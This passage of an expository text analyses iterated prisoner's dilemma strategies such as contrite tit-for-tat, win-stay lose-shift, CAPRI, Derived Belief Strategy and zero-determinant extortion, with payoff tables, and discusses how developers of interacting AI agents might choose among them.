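In practice both kinds of error are likely to occur. A slip can end a quarrel that a misreading started, so CTFT's score depends mainly on the proportion of errors that are misreadings. When both kinds are rare, two CTFT players average about 2.91 if there is one misreading for every ten slips, and about 2.56 if the two are equally common. Making all errors rarer in the same proportion hardly changes these figures, because quarrels then start less often but last longer. A developer choosing between CTFT and GTFT therefore needs to know what kinds of errors the agents make as well as how many.

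### Contrition, Pavlov and Remorse

Boerlijst and colleagues studied CTFT as one of a large family of rules based on the previous round's moves and the players' standing. In each round, a player cooperates, defects with justification or defects without it. That gives nine combinations for two players, but they can't both defect with justification in the same round, because each would need the other to be in bad standing. A rule in this family is a list of eight probabilities of cooperating, one for each remaining combination, and in 256 of the rules every probability is zero or one. CTFT is one of these 256 and defects in two of the eight situations.

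They compared CTFT with two other rules that correct errors. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after 1 or 0. Remorse, which Boerlijst and colleagues introduced, cooperates if it is in bad standing or if both players cooperated in the previous round. After a slip between two Remorse players, the offender accepts one punishment. Both then defect once, which puts them both in bad standing, so they go back to cooperating.

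| Rule, against a copy of itself | Average loss per player after a slip | Play after a misreading |
|---|---|---|
| **CTFT** | 1 | alternating defection, averaging 2.5 |
| **WSLS** | 2.5 | cooperation returns |
| **Remorse** | 3 | a repeating cycle, averaging 1.75 |

CTFT recovers from slips with the least loss, but only WSLS also recovers from misreadings. In a population of defectors, CTFT can spread as easily as TFT can. WSLS does poorly there and, like GTFT, needs another rule to reduce the number of defectors first.

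Two rules that each correct errors when playing a copy of themselves may not correct them when playing each other. When slips are rare, CTFT and Remorse average about 2.71 against each other, although both use the same definition of standing. CTFT and WSLS do worse, at about 2.33, but WSLS and Remorse recover well together and average nearly 3. Agents from different developers could therefore have trouble cooperating even if each developer chose a rule that worked well in its own tests.

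To see which rules would evolve, Boerlijst and colleagues simulated populations in which mutants with random lists of eight probabilities kept appearing. Each simulation started from ALLD, had an implementation error rate of 0.001 and ran for at least a million steps. With a high temptation payoff (T = 5.5), 79 of 100 runs ended with CTFT or a mixture of similar rules, and the other 21 ended with Remorse or its relatives. With a low temptation payoff (T = 3.5), 71 runs ended with CTFT or its relatives and 20 with WSLS or its relatives. The remaining nine ended with Weakling, which cooperates only when it is in bad standing. A Weakling population swings between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

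These counts overstate CTFT's competitive strength. In a population split between CTFT and Remorse, neither has an advantage, and whichever starts with the larger share wins. Boerlijst and colleagues attribute CTFT's greater success to the larger number of mutants that play almost exactly as it does, which gave evolution more ways to reach it. The simulations also left out perception errors, and Boerlijst and colleagues conclude that CTFT can't persist when those occur too.

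They also offer a rule, Prudent Pavlov, that survives both kinds of error. It mostly plays like WSLS, but after any defection it returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It tracks this by labelling its own defections and doesn't record the opponent's standing, so two players can't disagree about standings. With the usual payoffs, Prudent Pavlov is an ESS when δ is above about 0.62. But it recovers more slowly, with each player losing about 4.5 points per error, and ALLD exploits it every third round.

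### Contrition depends on the partner

CTFT recovers quickly from either player's mistake only if its partner also accepts deserved punishment, which TFT doesn't. If a CTFT player defects by mistake against a TFT player, it accepts one retaliation and cooperation resumes. If the TFT player defects by mistake, CTFT retaliates, TFT copies the retaliation, and the two begin to take turns defecting. With rare mistakes on both sides, they spend four ninths of their rounds cooperating, four ninths alternating and one ninth in mutual defection, for an average payoff of about 2.56 per round. GTFT averages close to 3 against the same TFT player, because its forgiveness ends the retaliation regardless of who made the mistake.

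This helps to explain what Wu and Axelrod found using tournaments, theoretical analysis and ecological simulation, in which successful rules become more common. Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. When the other players had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat (CTFT) was even more effective, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) was not robust.

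Neill (2001), in *Optimality Under Noise*, found a similar pattern in the alternating prisoner's dilemma, where the players take turns to move. He studied two families of rules, Firm But Fair and Firm Pavlov. Firm But Fair normally defects only after the opponent has exploited it, and its unlimited-memory version is equivalent to CTFT. Firm Pavlov is similar but also keeps exploiting an opponent that doesn't retaliate.

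Neill ran four tournaments with 63 rules, at implementation error rates of 0.01 and 0.05 and with T set at 4 or 5. Versions of Firm Pavlov that remembered five moves won all four. CTFT and the unlimited-memory Firm Pavlov did poorly, and Neill suspected that unforgiving rules with short memories caused this. In the alternating game, an error by TFT against CTFT leads to lasting mutual defection. Neill removed five rules that never forgave, including TFT, and reran the tournament at an error rate of 0.01, and the unlimited-memory Firm Pavlov won.

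CTFT did much better when Neill measured evolutionary success. For each pair of rules, he worked out which would take over if two large populations mixed. CTFT won both of these contests and had the advantage over every other rule. But 56 of the 63 rules belonged to the two families that Neill was studying, so this result depends heavily on his choice of opponents. When he scored the same 63 rules against all 256 deterministic rules with a three-move memory, Firm Pavlov rules took the top 15 places. CTFT never takes advantage of unconditional cooperators, which lowered its score against this broader field.

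### How much the players have to remember

A list of recent moves can't fully replace standing. Boerlijst and colleagues give the example of two players who have long taken turns defecting. Only the player who defected first is in the wrong, and if that defection is no longer among the moves they remember, they can't tell from those moves who it was.

Neill proved that a rule that remembers only the last n moves cannot both recover from every series of errors and give ALLD nothing in the long run. If the rule always defects when all n moves were defections, some series of errors will trap two copies of it in mutual defection. If it sometimes cooperates in that situation, ALLD can exploit it repeatedly.

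CTFT avoids this dilemma with one extra bit of memory, which records who last defected without provocation. The bit stays correct however long the retaliation lasts. When errors are fairly rare, remembering a short list of moves works nearly as well. Neill's five-move version of Firm But Fair, with no random forgiveness, achieved at least 90% of the possible gain from cooperating with a copy of itself at error rates up to about 0.09. It also did almost as well against ALLD as any rule could.

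The extra bit is useful only if both players' records agree. In the alternating game, after a single misreading, each player's bit records the other as the offender. Both then defect on every turn until another error interrupts this, which is worse than the alternation that follows a misreading when they move simultaneously.

### What contrite AI agents would need

Two AI agents using CTFT would need a shared record of their moves and the same rules for judging them. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) classes standing as public information for this reason, and looks for a rule that works without it. The same difficulty arises in larger groups, where agents judge one another by how they treat third parties. According to *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, reputations support cooperation only if they are accurate and individuals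 agree on them. Otherwise, errors can set off a cascade of bad reputations that ends in defection.

A common log could solve the problem of misread moves, even if an agent consults it late. Suppose A misreads B's cooperation, retaliates and then checks the log. The log shows that B had cooperated, so A's retaliation was unjustified and A is in bad standing. A then accepts one punishment, and cooperation resumes. The log thus lets CTFT correct a misreading the way it corrects a slip. An apology might do the same if the other agent had reason to believe it.

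Each agent also needs to see in the log what it actually did. If an agent's payment fails without its knowledge, the agent will believe it cooperated while its partner sees a defection. When the partner retaliates, the agent will see this as unprovoked, and the two will keep retaliating as they do after a misreading. An agent using CTFT should therefore work out its standing from confirmed outcomes, not from the actions it meant to take.

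Even a complete log may not settle whether a move was a defection. It can record when one agent delivered work to another, but the two may still disagree about whether the work was good enough. If each judges by private information, CTFT loses its advantage, and GTFT is the better choice because it doesn't need the agents to agree.

A false record could be worse for a CTFT agent than no record. Suppose an opponent can write log entries and the agent trusts them over its own memory. The opponent can then defect in every round and report each time that the agent defected too. The agent will always appear to be in bad standing, so it will keep cooperating, as ALLC does against ALLD. CTFT therefore needs a log that neither agent can alter.

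## Win-stay, lose-shift and rules with longer memory

Unlike contrition, win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) doesn't need the players to agree about who is in the wrong. It repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and otherwise switches, so it cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund reported that WSLS did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations. They credited it with two advantages over TFT, correcting occasional mistakes and exploiting players who cooperate unconditionally.

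Suppose that A and B both use WSLS and that A defects by mistake in round 10:

| Round | A plays | B plays | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | C | C | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | D (by mistake) | C | 5 | 0 |
| 11 | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | C | C | 3 | 3 |

A earned 5 in round 10, so it defects again in round 11. B earned 0, so it switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both return to cooperation in round 12. Over rounds 10 and 11, A earns 6, the same as if it had cooperated, while B earns 1 instead of 6. A misread move leads to the same two bad rounds, starting one round later.

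The second advantage also begins with a mistake. If a WSLS player defects by accident against ALLC, it earns 5, so it keeps defecting until one of them makes another error. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) derives formulas for rare errors, by which WSLS averages 4 a round in such a match and ALLC averages 1.5. This difference stops ALLC from spreading by drift in a WSLS population, though it can spread that way among TFT players. A developer may still not want an agent that exploits a harmless partner for many rounds after one accident.

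### Persistent defectors

With the usual payoffs, WSLS playing against ALLD alternates between cooperating, which earns it 0, and defecting, which earns it 1, for an average of 0.5. ALLD earns 5 and 1 in turn, an average of (T + P)/2 = 3. Steady mutual cooperation also earns 3, so WSLS is on the boundary of stability.

Small departures from the ideal case let a lone defector do better than the residents of a WSLS population. With implementation errors at rate ε, ALLD earns 3 − 1.5ε per round against WSLS, while two WSLS players each earn about 3 − 5ε. The same happens without errors if the game may end after any round. With a continuation probability of δ = 0.9, ALLD earns an expected total of about 31.05 against WSLS, while a WSLS player earns 30 against another WSLS player.

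Other payoffs can make WSLS safe. If T were 4.5, ALLD would average only 2.75. In the donation game, WSLS can resist ALLD when the benefit of cooperation is more than twice its cost. Baek and colleagues tested WSLS against the other 15 deterministic memory-one rules in a simulated population of 100. When the cost was low, WSLS made up 26% of the population over time and ALLD 11%. When the cost exceeded half the benefit, WSLS fell to 8% and ALLD rose to 27%.

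A longer punishment also helps. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, studied "all-or-none" rules, which cooperate only if the players' moves matched in each of the last k rounds. WSLS is the case k = 1. With the usual payoffs, a player gains 2 from a single defection and loses 2 in each following round of mutual defection, so it breaks even after one such round and is worse off after two. Like Prudent Pavlov, the k = 2 rule lets ALLD exploit it only every third round, so ALLD averages 2.33.

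The extra safety raises the loss from each slip to 4.5 points per player, compared with 2.5 for WSLS. A designer could get the same protection without extra memory by making WSLS cooperate after mutual defection only half the time. ALLD would again average 2.33, but each player would lose 9.5 points per slip, about twice as much as with two rounds of memory, because both players have to return to cooperation in the same round.

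### Forgiver

Forgiver defects only after a round in which it cooperated and the other player defected. It then cooperates again, whatever the other player did. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied the strategy in the game where players take turns. If two Forgiver players, A and B, are cooperating in that game and A defects by mistake, B defects once, A defects once in response, and both go back to cooperating. A's response does no lasting harm because B was already due to cooperate.

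When both players move at once, each can respond only in the next round, which is too late to restore cooperation. If A defects by mistake in round 10, A cooperates in round 11 while B retaliates. In round 12, A retaliates for round 11, but B has returned to cooperating and treats A's defection as a new offence. The two then take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players would.

Forgiver still does better than TFT because any further error during alternation returns both players to cooperation. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, both keep cooperating. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both have defected, and two Forgivers then cooperate. Errors start and end alternation at the same rate, so the players spend half their rounds cooperating and half alternating. Their average payoff is (3 + 2.5)/2 = 2.75. ALLD earns about 3 against Forgiver, so a defector has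 a clear advantage in a Forgiver population.

Zagorsky and colleagues simulated the alternating game, in which players take turns, with a benefit three times the cost. Starting from random mixtures of strategies, 77% of the simulations ended in a cooperative population that was about 83% Forgiver. This is not evidence that Forgiver suits agents that act simultaneously.

### Self-play payoffs compared

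The table below gives self-play payoffs in a long game with implementation errors. The figures come from direct calculation with the usual payoffs, not from a published comparison.

| Rule | Payoff for small ε | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | 3 − ε | 2.99 | 2.89 |
| **CTFT** | 3 − 2ε | 2.98 | 2.81 |
| **GTFT (q = 1/3)** | 3 − 3ε | 2.97 | 2.74 |
| **WSLS** | 3 − 5ε | 2.95 | 2.60 |
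| **Forgiver** | 2.75 − ε | 2.74 | 2.65 |
| **TFT** | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| **Grim** | 1 + 4ε | 1.04 | 1.37 |

The WSLS row shows the method. Two WSLS players always intend the same move: cooperation if their last moves matched, and defection if they didn't. Their moves therefore differ only when exactly one of them errs, which has probability h = 2ε(1 − ε) in every round. It follows that both intend to cooperate in a share 1 − h of rounds and both intend to defect in a share h. The outcomes then have these probabilities:

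- Both cooperate: (1 − h)(1 − ε)² + hε²
- Both defect: (1 − h)ε² + h(1 − ε)²
- One cooperates and the other defects: h

With ε = 0.1, h is 0.18, and the probabilities of mutual cooperation, mutual defection and a mixed round are 0.666, 0.154 and 0.18. These outcomes are worth 3, 1 and an average of 2.5 points, so the self-play payoff is 1.998 + 0.154 + 0.45, or about 2.60. When ε is small, mutual defection and mixed rounds each occur about 2ε of the time. They yield 2 and 0.5 fewer points than mutual cooperation, which gives the loss of 5ε.

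The first four rules lose almost nothing when errors are rare, whereas the last three stay well below 3 however small ε is. But above an error rate of about 0.08, Forgiver earns more than WSLS, because under WSLS every mistake leads to a round of mutual defection.

Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, list how often each of the 16 deterministic memory-one rules cooperates with its copy as errors become rare. Their figures are consistent with the table: 1 for ALLC and WSLS, 3/4 for Forgiver, 1/2 for TFT and 0 for Grim. Only one other rule reaches 1, and of these three, only WSLS can be in equilibrium with its copy, and only if cooperation is valuable enough. A rule that recovers fully and is safe under the usual payoffs therefore needs an additional feature, such as GTFT's randomness, CTFT's standing or a longer memory.

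### Correcting one's own mistakes with TFT-ATFT

In *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, Su Do Yi, Seung Ki Baek and Jung-Kyoo Choi looked for a deterministic rule that uses only the moves of recent rounds and meets three requirements. Two copies of the rule must return to cooperation after errors, no opponent may exploit it repeatedly, and it must earn more than ALLC when they meet, so that ALLC cannot spread by drift. No memory-one rule meets all three, but four of the 65,536 deterministic rules that remember two rounds do. These four differ only in how they handle simultaneous mistakes.

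The one that recovers from those as well is TFT-ATFT. Anti-tit-for-tat (ATFT) plays the opposite of the opponent's last move. TFT-ATFT plays TFT until it notices that it has defected by mistake, which it can do because it remembers what TFT would have required. It then plays ATFT until cooperation returns. If A slips in round 10, the recovery goes like this:

| Round | A plays | B plays | Reason for A's move |
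|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | D (by mistake) | C | slip |
| 11 | D | D | opposite of B's C |
| 12 | C | D | opposite of B's D |
| 13 | C | C | opposite of B's D |

B plays ordinary TFT throughout. If A had gone back to cooperating in round 11, B would have retaliated and the usual alternation would have started. Instead, A defects a second time and then cooperates twice, which restores mutual cooperation. Each player earns 6 points over rounds 10 to 12 instead of 9, so each loses 3 points per slip.

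An opponent cannot exploit TFT-ATFT's recovery because only the player's own mistake can start it. A player that makes no mistakes plays pure TFT. If the opponent defects twice in a row against a cooperating player during the recovery, TFT-ATFT returns to TFT. Against ALLC, TFT-ATFT keeps defecting after a mistake, as WSLS does.

The design assumes that errors are rare, that both players see the moves actually made, and that the game is long compared with the time between errors. A second slip can interrupt the recovery. Depending on its timing, the players may end up alternating or defecting together until another slip ends the pattern. When these cases are included, direct calculation gives a self-play payoff of about 3 − 9ε.

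Misreadings are harder to repair than slips. Two rounds after a misreading, both players remember the same history again, but the mistaken retaliation has started them alternating, and only another error can stop it. Yi, Baek and Choi therefore conclude that cooperation survives misreadings only if misreadings are much rarer than slips.

In their test against the 16 deterministic memory-one rules, TFT-ATFT took over almost the whole population from 99.3% of 4,854 starting mixtures. But they had set the cost of cooperation at half the benefit, the threshold at which WSLS loses its stability. Hilbe and colleagues searched all deterministic memory-two rules at ε = 0.01 for cooperative rules against which a copy earns strictly more than any other deterministic memory-two rule. They found 11, which were all-or-none rules or delayed versions of them. TFT-ATFT wasn't among the 11, so at that error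 rate some other rule does at least as well against TFT-ATFT as a copy of TFT-ATFT does.

### Friendly rivals and CAPRI

Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, call a rule a friendly rival if it is both a partner, which cooperates fully with its copy, and a rival, which no opponent out-earns. They test for this by checking whether the rule is efficient and defensible. A rule is efficient if two copies cooperate all the time in the limit of rare errors. It is defensible if, when nobody errs, no opponent can outscore it in the long run, regardless of the opening moves or how much the opponent remembers.

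A rule that meets both criteria gives no opponent a reason to exploit it. Two players can earn at most 6 points in total per round, so an opponent that never earns more than the friendly rival can average at most 3, which it would get by cooperating. This argument doesn't depend on the exact payoffs, whereas the limit on GTFT's forgiveness does. A developer could even publish the rule, since knowing it wouldn't help an opponent outscore it.

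Friendly rivals are rare. There are none among memory-one rules and eight among deterministic memory-two rules. With three rounds of memory there are about 7 trillion, but that is only around four in every ten million of the possible rules. Murase and Baek found them by supercomputer and singled out one that people can easily describe. Its name, CAPRI, comes from its five instructions:

1. Cooperate after mutual cooperation.
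2. Accept punishment after defecting by mistake, and keep cooperating.
3. Punish the other player's defection from mutual cooperation by defecting once, then cooperate again.
4. Recover cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
5. In all other cases, defect.

After a slip, the offender cooperates, the other player defects once, and cooperation resumes. CTFT recovers in the same way, and each player loses 1 point. No defensible rule can recover faster, because it must retaliate at least once.

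CAPRI needs a third round of memory to distinguish two situations. In the first, the player defected by mistake and its opponent is now punishing it, so the player should cooperate. In the second, the player has just punished a defection and the opponent has defected again. The last two rounds are identical, so a two-round version of the rule would have to cooperate in both situations, and an opponent that alternated between defection and cooperation would average 3.25 a round against it. The third round shows which player defected first. CAPRI therefore punishes an alternating opponent once, cooperates once, and then defects for as long as the alternation continues.

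Murase and Baek assume an endless game with rare implementation errors, and their criteria describe what happens as the error rate ε approaches zero. At realistic error rates, CAPRI is more fragile than its two-round recovery suggests. According to its published table of moves, if a second error by either player comes within three rounds of the first, the fifth instruction applies and both players defect until one of them cooperates by mistake, which takes an average of 1/(2ε) rounds.

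These long stretches of defection account for most of CAPRI's losses. Close pairs of slips and simultaneous slips trap the players about 13ε² times per round. Multiplying by the average length of a stretch shows that they spend about 6.5ε of their time in mutual defection, losing 2 points a round. Adding the 2ε lost in ordinary recoveries gives a self-play payoff of about 3 − 15ε. CAPRI therefore loses three times as much to errors as WSLS does, although it repairs an isolated slip faster.

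A single misreading has the same result. If A misreads B's cooperation as defection, A punishes B, B punishes A, and each agent's record shows the other defecting first. Within four rounds both are defecting, and one more misreading won't restore cooperation. A developer who expects misread moves should choose GTFT or WSLS over CAPRI.

In Murase and Baek's evolutionary simulations, CAPRI was the most common single rule across almost all the population sizes, benefits and error rates they tried, and it did better than TFT-ATFT. Its other competitors were all reactive strategies, so the simulations don't show how it would fare against WSLS, the all-or-none rules or CTFT.

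### Filtering noise by modelling the opponent

All the rules so far respond to a pattern of moves without asking what the opponent usually does. Tsz-Chiu Au and Dana Nau's Derived Belief Strategy (DBS) builds a model of the opponent and uses it to judge whether an unexpected defection was an accident. Au and Nau (2006), in *Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments*, describe how it works:

1. DBS starts with a guess about the opponent's rule, such as TFT, and revises it from recent moves. If the opponent has always responded to a situation in the same way, the model treats that response as certain. Otherwise it records a probability.
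2. When a move contradicts a response that the model treats as certain, DBS leaves the model unchanged at first and watches the next few rounds.
3. If the contradiction doesn't recur, DBS has in effect dismissed it as noise. If it recurs several times, DBS replaces the certain response with a probability.
4. DBS chooses each of its own moves by searching ahead for the sequence that would earn it the most if the opponent behaved as the model predicts.

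Suppose a TFT player defects by accident after a long run of cooperation. An opponent that also played TFT would retaliate and start the alternating defections. DBS still predicts that the TFT player will return cooperation, so it keeps cooperating and the episode ends after one round. Unlike GTFT, which forgives at random, DBS forgives defections that don't fit the other player's past behavior. It is still a fixed strategy because its code doesn't change, but it takes a long stretch of history into account.

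Au and Nau entered nine versions of DBS in the noisy category of the 2005 Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma competition, where each move had a 10% chance of being flipped. Among the 165 entrants, seven versions finished in the top ten, all nine finished in the top 25, and the best came third with an average score of 408.0. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, came 30th, and TFT came 33rd.

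Two programs ranked above DBS by colluding. The rules let each participant enter up to 20 programs, and the winner, BWIN, had 19 helpers that cooperated while it defected against them. BWIN scored 433.8, but BWIN and its helpers averaged only 379.9, less than any version of DBS. According to Au and Nau's analysis, the best version of DBS would have won if teams had been limited to fewer than ten programs.

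This is stronger evidence for noise filtering than a self-play figure would be, because DBS faced a large field of strategies designed by other people, at a high error rate. But most entrants followed clear, deterministic patterns, and Au and Nau attribute DBS's success to this. DBS can make fewer firm predictions about an opponent that randomises, so it is less able to tell accidental moves from deliberate ones.

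DBS can judge whether a move was an accident only from how often such moves occur, so an opponent that understood the filter could space out deliberate defections to look like noise. If it defected once every ten rounds and DBS excused it each time, the opponent would average 3.2 a round and DBS 2.7. With a lower tolerance, DBS would detect this opponent sooner, but it would also retaliate against more genuine accidents.

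## Opponents that probe, extort or learn

An opponent that wants to exploit a fixed rule first has to find out what the rule tolerates. Steady cooperation won't reveal this, so the opponent has to defect and watch the reply. *Active Player Modeling in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that no strategy wins against every type of opponent, so it helps to know which type a player is facing.

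### Test defections

The simplest test is for an opponent to defect once during mutual cooperation and then cooperate again. The opponent loses 1 point by doing this against TFT and gains 2 points against ALLC. Against GTFT, the loss shrinks as q rises and reaches zero at q = 1/3.

An opponent can defect and use each reply to update its estimate of which rule it faces. Suppose it starts by considering ALLC, TFT and GTFT with q = 0.4 equally likely, and nobody makes errors. If the rule retaliates, it can't be ALLC, and the probability that it is TFT rises to 62.5%. If the rule cooperates despite the defection, it can't be TFT, and the probability that it is ALLC rises to 71%, or to 94% after three forgiven defections in a row.

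Measuring q takes longer. An opponent needs about 200 tests to estimate q to within 0.07, roughly the difference between 0.4 and the safe limit of 1/3. But it loses little by testing when q is close to the limit, and it gains by testing when q is above the limit. A developer therefore can't rely on losses from testing to protect a rule that forgives slightly too much.

Once the opponent knows the rule, it can quickly find a best reply. Lesigang and colleagues cite a proof that at least one best reply to a memory-one rule is itself a memory-one rule without randomness. There are only 16 such rules, not counting the choice of opening move. A longer memory can help an opponent identify the rule, but not exploit it afterwards. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) proved that for every long-memory strategy, some memory-one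 strategy produces the same scores against a memory-one player.

In a long game without errors, a prober would find the following:

| Fixed rule | Reply to a test defection | Opponent's best reply | Opponent earns | Fixed player earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC** | cooperates | always defect | 5 | 0 |
| **TFT** | defects | always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| **GTFT, q = 0.4** | cooperates 40% of the time | alternate | 3.1 | 2.1 |
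| **GTFT, q = 0.7** | cooperates 70% of the time | always defect | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| **CTFT** | defects | always cooperate | 3 | 3 |

Against GTFT, constant defection overtakes alternation as the best reply at q = 0.6.

The prober can't distinguish CTFT from TFT until the CTFT player makes a mistake, and even then the knowledge is of little use. The prober earns 0 in the round of the mistake and can earn 5 in the next by defecting while CTFT accepts the punishment and cooperates. That is 1 point less than two rounds of steady cooperation would earn. If the prober defects again after that, CTFT retaliates.

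Grim makes testing risky, but this gives other cooperators only limited protection. Suppose an opponent believes it faces either Grim or ALLC, with a continuation probability of 0.9. If it defects as a test, its expected total is 14 points against Grim and 50 against ALLC, where it can keep defecting. Cooperating earns 30 against either. Testing therefore has the higher expected total unless the probability of facing Grim is above about 56%.

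### How extortion works

A more ambitious opponent can commit to a rule of its own and let the other player adapt. Press and Dyson discovered a large class of memory-one rules that fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. They called these zero-determinant (ZD) strategies because a determinant in the proof becomes zero.

An extortionate ZD strategy enforces the relation

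s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P),

where s_X is the extorter's average payoff, s_Y is the other player's, and χ is a number above 1 called the extortion factor. Each side of the relation concerns a player's surplus, meaning what it earns above the payoff for mutual defection. With χ = 3, the extorter's surplus is always three times the other player's.

To build such a rule, the extorter takes each possible outcome of a round, subtracts three times the other player's surplus from its own, and divides the result by 26. It then adds this number to 1 if it cooperated in that round, or to 0 if it defected, to get its probability of cooperating in the next round.

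| Last round (extorter's move first) | Extorter's surplus | Other's surplus | First minus 3 × second | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 ≈ 0.85 |
| **CD** | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 0.5 |
| **DC** | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 ≈ 0.27 |
| **DD** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The divisor can be any number from 13 upwards, and 26 is the one that Press and Dyson use in their example.

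Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, give a short argument for why this works. Over a long game, a player must switch from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back. If v_CC is the share of rounds that end in CC, and likewise for the other outcomes, this balance requires

4v_CC + 13v_CD = 7v_DC.

Writing out s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1) in terms of the same shares gives the same equation. The argument uses only the extorter's probabilities, so the other player can't escape the relation by choosing a different strategy. Press and Dyson also proved that changing strategy rapidly doesn't break the relation.

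The victim can still decide how large both surpluses are. If it always cooperates, the extorter stops cooperating with probability 4/26 and resumes with probability 7/26, so the extorter cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. The victim earns 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91. The extorter earns the same amount plus 5 × 4/11, or about 3.73. A higher χ increases the extorter's best possible payoff, up to a limit of 4.33, but pushes the victim's payoff towards 1, where the victim has no reason to cooperate.

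### Why a payoff-maximising learner gives in

Suppose a learner starts by always defecting against this extorter, so both earn 1 point per round. If the learner cooperates once, it earns 0 instead of 1 in that round. The extorter then cooperates with probability 7/26. If it does, and the learner has gone back to defecting, the extorter cooperates for two rounds on average, and the learner earns 4 extra points in each. The expected gain from cooperating once is 2 × 4 × 7/26 − 1, or about 1.15 points.

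The learner therefore has an incentive to cooperate more, and every increase in its surplus raises the extorter's by three times as much. Press and Dyson simulated an extorter with χ = 5 against learners that repeatedly made small changes to raise their own payoff. In every run, the learner reached its best available payoff, about 1.59, while the extorter earned 3.94. They did not prove that this always happens, and their formula shows that the first step can be unprofitable when mutual defection pays nearly as well as mutual cooperation.

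The learner gives in because it treats the extorter's rule as part of its environment. A player that realises the extorter might change its rule can refuse to cooperate in the hope of a better offer. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. If the extorter's rule is fixed, refusing only lowers both players' payoffs.

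### Why extortion fails against tit-for-tat

TFT is itself a ZD strategy, with χ = 1. In a long game it gives both players equal payoffs, while the extorter's rule gives the extorter three times the other player's surplus. Both can be true only if each surplus is zero. The extorter eventually defects after mutual cooperation, TFT retaliates, and the two end up in mutual defection. They stay there because the extorter never cooperates after mutual defection and TFT copies the extorter. *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma* (Young, 2017) found that TFT is also an efficient defence against extortion when the players don't move at the same time.

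The TFT player avoids an unequal division but still gets a low payoff. It earns 1 a round, when it could have earned 1.91 by giving in. The extorter loses more, since it also earns 1 but could have earned 3.73 against a player that gave in.

Extortion also fails when two extorters meet. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak pointed out in the online discussion *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012) that if two players each follow a rule that guarantees them twice what the other gets, both get nothing. Extortion therefore works only against players who adapt or who cooperate regardless.

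### Generous rules, partners and rivals

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a generous counterpart of extortion. A generous ZD strategy measures losses from mutual cooperation instead of gains over mutual defection. With χ again above 1, it enforces

R − s_own = χ(R − s_opponent).

If χ = 2, the generous player's score falls short of 3 by twice as much as its opponent's. One such rule always cooperates after its opponent cooperates. After its opponent defects, it cooperates with probability 1/8 if it cooperated in that round and 1/4 if it also defected. Against ALLD, it earns about 0.78 a round and ALLD earns about 1.89, less than the 3 ALLD would have earned by cooperating. Stewart and Plotkin found that selection favours generous rules over extortionate ones in all but very small populations.

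Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund define a partner as a strategy that never defects first and earns less than R only if its opponent does too. Generous ZD strategies are partners, and so is GTFT as long as q stays below its safe limit. With the usual payoffs, extortionate ZD strategies are rivals, meaning that no opponent can earn more than they do.

A developer can check whether a memory-one rule that never defects first is a partner by playing it against only two opponents. One always defects, and the other defects in the first round, cooperates until both players have cooperated in the same round, and then defects again. Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund prove that if both opponents average less than 3, no opponent can average 3 or more unless the rule also averages 3. This check assumes error-free play and known payoffs.

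If the game may end after any round, no rule can be both a partner and a rival, which never falls behind its opponent. A partner has to cooperate in the first round, so ALLD takes a 5-point lead that the partner may never make up. The friendly rivals described earlier, such as CAPRI, avoid this conflict only because one round has no effect on the average of an endless game.

Whether this sacrifice matters depends on what the agent's owner wants. In the same online discussion, Dyson commented on a tournament in which Stewart and Plotkin had entered two ZD strategies, one generous and one extortionate. The generous strategy had a high total score but won few of its matches, while the extortionate one won many matches but had a low total score. A firm that wants its purchasing agent to get good terms from many suppliers should care about the total, but a firm whose agent is competing for a fixed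 market may care more about staying ahead of its rival.

### How an unbending rule can teach a learner

A fixed strategy can also help a cooperator, as it helps an extorter, because a learning opponent has to adapt to a player that won't. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for fixed rules that make extortion unprofitable. They call a rule "unbending" if an extorter playing against it earns less as the extorter raises χ, so the extorter does best with a fair split.

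The generous rule described above has this property. Its relation and the extorter's together determine both payoffs, which direct calculation gives as follows:

| Extortion factor χ | Extorter earns against ALLC | Extorter earns against the generous rule | Generous rule earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (fair)** | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| **1.5** | 3.31 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| **2** | 3.50 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
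| **3** | 3.73 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| **5** | 3.94 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

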